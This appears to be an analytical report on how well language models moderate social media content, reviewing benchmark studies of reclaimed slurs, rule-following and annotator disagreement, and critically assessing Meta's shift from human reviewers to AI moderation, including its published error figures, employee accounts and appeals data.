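In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested GPT-4o, three small general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation on 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and a slur for gay men. The models had to decide whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that members of the group were using the slur with pride or affection. All eight are well behind current models.

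The reference labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), for which 21 members of the affected communities labeled the posts. Chance and Chang used the majority answer, and the models agreed with it at a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers had expanded the prompt.

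But the annotators hardly agreed with one another either. Their alpha on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the slur for gay men, and −0.03 for the n-word. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost all their kappas were negative and the highest was 0.04. When annotators agree no better than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, so another person from the same community might well have scored near zero against it too.

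Someone could use the existing labels to compare the models with people directly, by scoring each annotator and the models against the majority of the other annotators. Until that is done, the audit can't show that models are worse than people at recognising reclaimed slurs.

The way Chance and colleagues collected the labels helps explain the low agreement. They wanted to learn what community members thought, so they gave no training and asked for personal judgements. The annotators saw only the text, without the author's profile or the conversation. Two of them disagreed about a post that mentioned lemonade because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense. Trained moderators with a written rule and more context would probably agree more often, and a model with the same rule and context might also do better.

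The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. The expanded prompt did, and it also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With the expanded prompt, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Google's Gemma 2, but fell for two other small models. Chance and Chang attribute the changes to the definitions, but some of the gain may have come from telling the models that the author belonged to the group.

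Annotators want platforms to treat a post differently depending on who wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not. They compared the answers with scores from Perspective, an older Google tool that rates how abusive a text is. For the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 if the author belonged to the group and 0.14 if not. Perspective scores only the text, so it gave each post the same score in both cases.

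### Failing to recognise a reclaimed slur, or banning it anyway

A model may flag a reclaimed slur because it misclassifies the post as abuse, or because its policy bans the word no matter who uses it. The audit mostly can't distinguish between these explanations. Three of the moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, don't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted any post they flagged as a policy violation as a "derogatory" answer. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but it also flagged nearly every derogatory one. Its developers had built it mainly to check requests to chatbots.

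LlamaGuard 3's results are easier to interpret because its hate policy covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur normally doesn't do. The model still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the slur for gay men at high rates, which a ban on the words themselves can't explain.

The test of ShieldGemma, a Google system, comes closest to separating a failure to recognise reclaimed slurs from the correct application of a policy that bans them. ShieldGemma's prompt includes its policy, which explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so flagging a reclaimed slur may be correct under that policy. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. If ShieldGemma could already distinguish reclaimed uses and flagged them only because of the ban, this change should have lowered its scores for those posts and left its scores for derogatory posts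 the same.

The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it had become more lenient overall. Calling every post reclaimed would have given an F1 of about 0.74.

Changing the policy therefore did little to help ShieldGemma tell the two uses apart. Current models may do better, but the problem remains. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, eight of which contained a reclaimed slur.

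### Several violations at once

A single post may contain a racist insult, a threat and a sexual remark, and a platform may need to record all three. Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 1,400 English texts, 980 of which broke at least one rule. About four-fifths of those broke more than one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. Micro-F1 weights every instance equally, so common violations dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each type of violation, so the 34 instances of drug abuse count as much as the 575 insults. The gap shows that Gemini did much worse on rare violations, though scores based on 34 instances are imprecise.

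The texts and labels came largely from models. Grok-3 combined simpler posts to create texts with several violations. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o then labelled them, and human experts decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. If two of the models missed the same violation, their answer became the reference, and a rater that caught the violation was marked wrong. This could have favoured the three labelling models when they were tested on the same texts. The advantage can't have been decisive, because GLM-4.5, which had no part in the labelling, matched DeepSeek's micro-F1 of 0.83.

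Dong and colleagues did not test human moderators, who may also record only the obvious insult when they have to choose from a long list of violations. This error matters less for platforms that only need to decide whether to remove a post than for those that need accurate statistics or different penalties for each violation.

### Rules that change with the setting

Dong and colleagues used another 2,000 texts to test whether models could apply different rules to the same content. They wrote four sets of rules, for news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. For example, the shopping site banned all insults, while the esports chat banned only insults about gender. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed.

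GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it react to offensive words even when the rules allowed them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without an experiment, describes a related problem. A platform's prompt ranks below the model developer's instructions, so those instructions may override the platform's rules.

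Both explanations are plausible, but the fall in precision is weak evidence for them. The texts included 591 general insults, all of which the shopping site banned, and only 176 insults about gender. Violations were therefore probably much rarer under the esports rules, which would lower precision by itself. If the share of forbidden posts fell from 50% to about 29%, precision would drop from 0.72 to 0.51 even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. Comparing false positive rates would show more clearly whether GPT-4.1 was ignoring the rules.

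Giving the models two worked examples raised their average F1 on this task by 0.03. Reasoning had mixed effects. Dong and colleagues conclude that it can hurt strict rule-following, and it lowered scores on the test with several violations. But on the test with changing rules, DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 with reasoning and 0.60 without. People did not take this test either, though moderators who switch between four sets of rules would presumably also make mistakes.

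### Posts that divide people

Annotators often disagree. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes a dataset of offensive language in which all five annotators agreed on only 42% of posts. Models struggled to predict how the annotators' answers would split.

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble with offensive-language posts that annotators disagreed about, and were often overconfident in labelling them. Training on such posts improved accuracy and agreement with human judgement. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Twitch's built-in chat filter, which caught a smaller share of hateful posts when the researchers included posts with less annotator agreement. Both studies used labels supplied by people, and neither compared human performance with the software's.

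Accuracy falls on these posts partly because it is measured against the majority label, and annotators disagree about that label. If five annotators split three to two, one chosen at random matches the majority 60% of the time, compared with 100% on a unanimous post. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% on unanimous posts to 60% on posts split three to two therefore does about as well on the split posts as an ordinary annotator. The overconfidence is still a fault, because a model that is right 60% of the time should not report 95% confidence.

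Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people and models struggle with the same texts, although their tasks came from political science, not moderation. Texts that the doctoral students disagreed on also tended to cause disagreement among the crowdworkers and among the models. A text that divides all three groups is probably either ambiguous or not covered by the codebook.

The student raters also agreed poorly on hard texts, although a trained team might do better. This is an exception to the usual account of hard cases.

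Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that researchers handle such texts by first labeling a small random sample by hand and repairing the codebook, then running several models and reviewing the texts on which they disagree. If disagreements remain, researchers would report a range. Suppose the models agree that 150 of 1,000 posts break a rule and that 770 don't, but split on the other 80. In a simple version of this idea, the violation rate is between 15% and 23%, depending on how many of the 80 count as violations.

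*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports using disagreement between models to find difficult cases. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and the models' combined answer was less accurate where they disagreed more. Models from different companies disagreed more than models from the same company, so a panel that mixes companies finds more of the difficult cases. The study used the experts' labels as the reference and did not test the experts' own accuracy.

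A model's stated confidence is an easier signal to collect, but how well it separates correct answers from errors varies by model. In Wang and Song's test, a correct answer from GLM had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with 78% for MiniMax. MiniMax also reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its errors, so a platform that sent only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss most of MiniMax's errors.

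Models can also agree on a wrong answer. All four of Wang and Song's models mislabelled the same 26 sentences, whereas about three such cases would be expected if their errors were independent. A system that sent sentences to a reviewer only when the models disagreed would have missed all 26.

### Different readings of the rule

Of those 26 sentences, 24 contained abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as calling someone "human garbage". HateCheck labels these as not hateful because its definition of hate speech covers only speech that targets a protected group. The models used a broader meaning of the term, as many people would. This is an error under a written definition, but a different kind of error from misunderstanding the sentence.

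Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the prompt for the sentences about the seven groups. The definition lists sex and gender identity, but Hy4's gap for women shrank only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. HateCheck's labels count immigrants as a protected group, but its definition mentions national or ethnic origin, not immigration status. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 labeled 13 hateful sentences about immigrants as not hateful, though it had labeled them correctly without it, giving the reason that the definition didn't list immigrants.

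Those 13 answers count as errors under the labels. A lawyer might defend them, but a moderator who knew what the authors meant would flag the sentences. If a platform found such a case, its policy experts could add the missing group and relabel the posts. Without that decision, nobody can say whether a literal or a generous reading makes for better moderation. Even people who know a policy well may disagree, as two of ModerationBench's authors did when judging which of two models had made the better decision.

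Neumann and colleagues argue that moderators settle such questions by talking to one another, hearing appeals and learning how a community's norms change. Pasting the rule into a prompt leaves this out. Their argument applies equally to an outsourced moderator who has a rulebook and no discretion, so it supports having people adjudicate more strongly than it supports using people at every stage. A platform could let a model handle ordinary posts while people decide what the rule should mean.

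### Whose views the models match

When groups of people differ in their ratings, a model that matches the average may match some groups better than others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (2025) examined about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive language. The correlation between the models' labels and the combined human labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and model.

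The differences between ethnic groups were not consistent. GPT-4o mini's correlation with the groups' ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 in one dataset and from 0.41 to 0.66 in another. Race influenced how well the models matched people, but demographic traits explained less of the variation than the difficulty of the text, how readily a rater took offence, and how much members of a group agreed with each other. Models matched people better when the raters took offence more readily, and worse when the text was difficult.

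These correlations can't show whether a human rater would have represented the groups better than the models did, because *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* used human ratings as the standard for the models. Omar and colleagues' test on DICES-350 did compare models with people within each group. Most of the models that passed overall failed narrowly in one of the groups.

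Hiring a moderator from the affected group may not solve the problem. Chance and colleagues' annotators all belonged to the communities whose slurs they judged, but still disagreed about which posts a platform should report. A platform that gives one group's judgement more weight on a particular rule still has to decide what to do when members of that group disagree.

### Languages other than English

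Most of these tests are in English. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators on a 5% sample. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 in Hindi and 0.63 in Kannada. It also varied by type of content, from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

The difference between Hindi and Kannada could mean that GPT-4o reads Kannada less well, or that the Kannada items were harder to judge. To tell which, researchers need to know how often two people agree in each language. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech about identity, and also had 55 people from varied backgrounds independently label 100 representative samples under the same task definitions. The agreement among these people gives an estimate of how consistent even a good rater could be in Bangla.

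A model's performance in a language also matters less if few people moderate posts in that language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated how much exposure to hateful tweets moderators could prevent at the staffing levels platforms report. In the simulation, moderators meaningfully reduced exposure in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. Full automation was a poor substitute in every language studied, because it either removed many acceptable posts or missed much of the hate speech. Automated detectors were more useful for choosing which posts reviewers should see first, but this still requires enough reviewers who can read languages such as Arabic.

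## Reports from platforms that replaced reviewers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is moving much of its review work from people to language models. It has released a few test results, all favourable to the models, but has said very little about how it ran the tests. Employees and campaign groups describe review errors in more detail, but they can rarely tell whether a model or a person made them.

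### Tests before the rollout

In 2025 Meta said that language models had begun to outperform people "for select policy areas", the American radio station WYSU (2025) reported. That December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the example of a test in which new models detected accounts that impersonated celebrities better than both the company's older automated systems and its human reviewers.

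On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce these models across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. Those firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The announcement included these results.

| Task | Result | Compared with |
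|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught, over 60% fewer mistakes | Human review teams |
| Scams to obtain login details | 5,000 attempts a day found and stopped | Review teams, which had caught none of these |
| Impersonation of celebrities | User reports down by over 80% | Earlier user reports |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | Views down by 7% | Earlier views |

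Only the solicitation result compares models with people on both missed violations and mistakes, and it is hard to interpret. If the reviewers and the model judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, since the model can't have caught more than all of them. That would be very poor for professionals. Zefr's reviewers caught 97% of risky videos, though on a measure that favoured them. If the model instead read many posts that no reviewer saw, as Gemini did on Bluesky, it would have caught more violations mostly because it read more posts. The model's lower mistake rate is better evidence of skill, provided that Meta measured it on comparable posts.

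Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only after it consistently outperforms "our current methods". The experienced reviewers probably supply the reference labels, and the current methods are probably the usual mix of older software and frontline moderators. If so, the design is sensible and much like Pinterest's, but the models outperformed Meta's ordinary process, not its best reviewers as a reader could easily assume.

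### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

By June 2026 Meta was also reporting that, on average, its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, which retells a Financial Times report from that month, attributes the figures to initial tests since March.

Meta gave these figures without a base rate, the source of the reference labels, the languages it tested or the results for each policy. Making 13% fewer mistakes would lower an error rate of 10% to 8.7%, or one of 2% to 1.74%. Meta would need a very large test to tell the second difference from chance.

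It is also unclear what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose reviewers check posts that contain 1,200 violations. They remove 900 violations, miss 300, and also remove 100 acceptable posts. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 990. The number of acceptable posts it removes depends on how Meta defines a mistake.

| | Violations removed | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
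|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 900 | 300 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Model, with 13% fewer wrong removals | 990 | 210 | 87 | 8.1% |
| Model, with a 13% lower share of wrong removals | 990 | 210 | 94 | 8.7% |
| Model, with 13% fewer errors of both kinds | 990 | 210 | 138 | 12.2% |

If Meta counted wrong removals and missed violations together, the model could make fewer mistakes in total while removing 38% more acceptable posts. This reading is less likely, because Meta's wording, fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", fits wrong removals better. Meta could resolve the question by saying which errors it counted.

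Meta publishes a figure close to the 10% in the example. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of its removals was wrong, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. But this figure covers all removals, including those by automated systems, so it is not the error rate of the reviewers in the tests.

Even a small improvement would matter at Meta's scale. The company said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items its users produced that quarter, which could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals. If the true number were 50 million, a 13% reduction would prevent 6.5 million of them a quarter.

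An average can also hide policies on which the models do worse than people. If solicitation, with its 60% reduction, were one of ten equally weighted policy areas, the other nine would average a reduction of about 8%, and some could have got worse. Meta promised in March to switch only where a model had done consistently better in all its tests, but we can't tell from the average whether it kept that promise.

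On the day of the March announcement, Meta also published its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. Its summary of the results does not separate the models' mistakes from the reviewers', but it shows how much the choice of reference label can matter. The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered the labels on the samples it uses to estimate prevalence. This change in labelling raised the estimate by about half, so a 10% gain in violations found is hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the test.

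Meta also said AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports, as it already does every day at Pinterest. This could make the estimates cheaper and more consistent. But if the models that remove posts and the models that measure prevalence miss the same kind of violation, the published rate will be too low. To detect this error, Meta would need people to label some of the sample independently.

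The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded soon after the announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also called for Meta to collect more data, publish its assessment findings and accept independent oversight during the change.

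### Half of the reviews

The rollout seems to have been faster than "the next few years" suggested. According to the Financial Times report, as retold in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had taken over half of all human review requests. Meta expected them to handle nine in ten requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said this would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason.

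The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta moved the first half of its human review requests to the new systems in 2025, but World Journal dates the move to 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy those systems. In either case, the move affected less than half of all moderation, because Meta's older software already made many decisions without a reviewer.

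Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. These are probably better labels than first decisions because someone has looked at the post again, but they are a skewed sample because they cover only disputed posts. If the same reviewers supplied the reference labels for Meta's tests, misreadings shared by the models and the reviewers would raise the models' scores, as apparently happened with DeBERTa in Nahum and colleagues' experiment. A company with fewer reviewers will also have fewer new human decisions to train its models on when it changes a rule.

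Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. The tests at Zefr and Pinterest showed that results for one model don't carry over to another. In November, Meta again quoted 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations, this time attributing the figures to its "latest tests". Unless new tests produced exactly the same averages, the figures were at least five months old and may partly describe Gemini rather than the current model.

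### What employees describe

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who were worried about the change. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess" and found that some teams they tried to contact no longer existed. The employees said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users, even those who knew someone at the company, now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

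Accounts of the staff cuts differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), on the news site bdnews24, reports cuts of half or two-thirds, which would leave some teams with a third of their staff. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, also reports that half or a third remained.

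Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone, that claims of political bias were baseless, and that users could appeal. It then gave the 13% and 10% figures.

The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose reviewers were wrong on 10% of posts in every language. If a model's error rate is 7.5% in the languages that account for 80% of posts and 13.5% in the rest, its average error rate is 8.7%. That matches Meta's 13% improvement, but errors in the smaller languages would rise by about a third. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously, but these figures measure coverage, not accuracy. Controlled tests also give some reason to expect uneven results across languages.

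The employees were well placed to notice kinds of failure that Meta doesn't publish, but less able to judge how common they were, because disputed decisions reach staff far more often than correct ones do. They also didn't compare the models' error rate with that of the reviewers who had left. Some of their complaints are about staffing. Having nobody to answer when a user disputes a decision is a serious fault in the system, whether or not a model made the original decision.

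According to Infobae, the employees argued that an AI system's mistakes reach more users because it works so much faster than a person. Meta itself reported a sudden failure, although it may not have involved a language model. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period, a larger effect than one reviewer's mistakes could have.

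### Counting takedowns

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026. According to bdnews24, all of them were on Meta's platforms, but Infobae reports that only 514 (78%) were. The lower figure is more credible because Infobae also gives the total for all platforms. The organisation's founder, Martha Dimitratou, also referred broadly to "platform censorship" when she gave a running count of over 500 cases for the year (Geese, 2026, *How Meta/Instagram is silencing progressive voices*).

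Repro Uncensored counted 210 incidents on Meta in 2025. The monthly rate appears to have risen sixfold if all 657 incidents are compared with that number, and fivefold if only the 514 are. Even the smaller increase is large, but the count was already climbing before the new rollout, from 81 in 2024 to 210 in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The 2026 period also includes more than two months before Meta's March announcement.

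The totals also depend on who reports an incident. In April 2026, Repro Uncensored received over 130 reports from users, its highest monthly number since 2024, according to Flash's *Χρήστες ισχυρίζονται ότι το Instagram λογοκρίνει τις αναρτήσεις τους*. That month, Instagram deleted the account of Bellesa, a sex-toy shop with more than 700,000 followers, and a viral post drew attention to the issue. This publicity probably encouraged others to report their own cases. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that the company makes mistakes and said it had restored some accounts after appeals, so at least some complaints were justified.

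Like Meta, Repro Uncensored has an interest in the matter. It is taking legal action against the company in the Netherlands, which Dimitratou discusses in CIVICUS Lens' *SOCIAL MEDIA* (2026). This is no reason to dismiss the takedowns it has documented, many of which could be serious errors. But a documented takedown shows only that an account or post disappeared, not whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made the decision.

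A decision to restrict a post may not have involved Meta's own rules. ABP Live's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) found that Meta restricted 27.1 million items under local laws in the first half of 2026, 5.44 million of them in India. The posts restricted in India remained visible elsewhere. A user in India might well blame the new AI for a restriction that Meta imposed to comply with Indian law.

Even if a model made a wrong decision, a person might have made the same one. To find out, someone would have to show the post to reviewers who didn't know the model's decision. The test would also need to include posts the model handled correctly, since a list of complaints contains only its suspected failures.

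### Appeals and reversals

Appeals look more promising as evidence because somebody reconsiders the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many complaints users made about moderation decisions, how many of those decisions the platform reversed, and an estimated error rate for its automated tools. But comparing the reversal rate for automated decisions with the rate for human ones could be very misleading.

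Suppose a model and a team of reviewers each remove 1,000 posts, about 100 of them wrongly. The model handles spam, and most spammers don't appeal. The reviewers handle political posts, whose authors often do. Suppose also that every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Model, removing spam | Reviewers, removing political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 50 | 50 |
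| Appeals against correct removals | 20 | 450 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 71% | 10% |

The model looks seven times worse, although the error rates are equal. A platform can also reduce its reversals without improving its decisions, by making appeals harder to file or leaving them unanswered.

Many people never appeal. Lupa.cz's *Za poslední rok byl ze sociálních sítí smazán obsah osmi procentům Čechů* reports a survey in which 8% of Czechs had lost content on social media in the past year. Half of them appealed, and 14% of those succeeded, so about 7% of the people affected won an appeal. Because the other half never appealed, the share of wrong removals could be close to 7% or far above it. Some of the removals may not have been made by the platform, since in 45% of cases people didn't know who had removed their content.

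Infobae reports that only 98 of the 296 incidents in Repro Uncensored's count with a known appeal had a documented answer, and it is unclear whether a person gave any of those answers. But appeals at Meta also went unanswered before the 2026 rollout. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes 3,520 cases that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh collected from 2021 to 2025. The group filed 2,828 appeals for the people affected, and nearly half got no response.

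On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta explain more clearly why it disables accounts, make appeals more effective and have people review the difficult ones. Meta had already said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but these appeals are only a small part of what users dispute. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80% of the 326 Board recommendations it had answered. That figure doesn't show how often Meta committed only to explore a recommendation.

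Reversal rates wouldn't be a fair measure of error even if humans reviewed the appeals, because a reviewer who sees the first decision may tend to accept it, as reviewers did at Zefr. A better method is to draw decisions at random from the same queue, whether or not anyone appealed, and have policy experts judge the posts without knowing who or what made the first decision. Meta has the data to do this for both models and human reviewers.

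Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026) reports that YouTube removed 11.15 million videos for breaking its rules between April and June 2026, and that automated systems first detected 11 million of them. These figures don't show how many videos were removed without human review. YouTube has trained reviewers assess material that depends on context, so a person may have confirmed some of the removals.

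Appeals against removals also can't reveal violations that a platform left up. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of the 253, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The ADL chose and judged the items itself, and Meta had relaxed its rules in January 2025, so some may have been allowed. But in 20 cases, Instagram said it lacked the capacity to review the report. A model could help with those even if it were somewhat less accurate than a person, because they otherwise got no review.

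Users in the EU can take a platform's refusal to remove a post to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body. It considered 1,400 cases of reported hate speech that platforms had left up between April 2025 and March 2026, and found in about 70% that the platform should have acted. The rates were 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Facebook drew the most challenges of any platform but had the second-lowest rate of overturned decisions. The cases came from people who disagreed with a platform strongly enough to pursue a complaint, so the overall figure can't describe hate speech in general. GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* (2026) wrongly presents it in the headline as the share of all hate speech that platforms miss.
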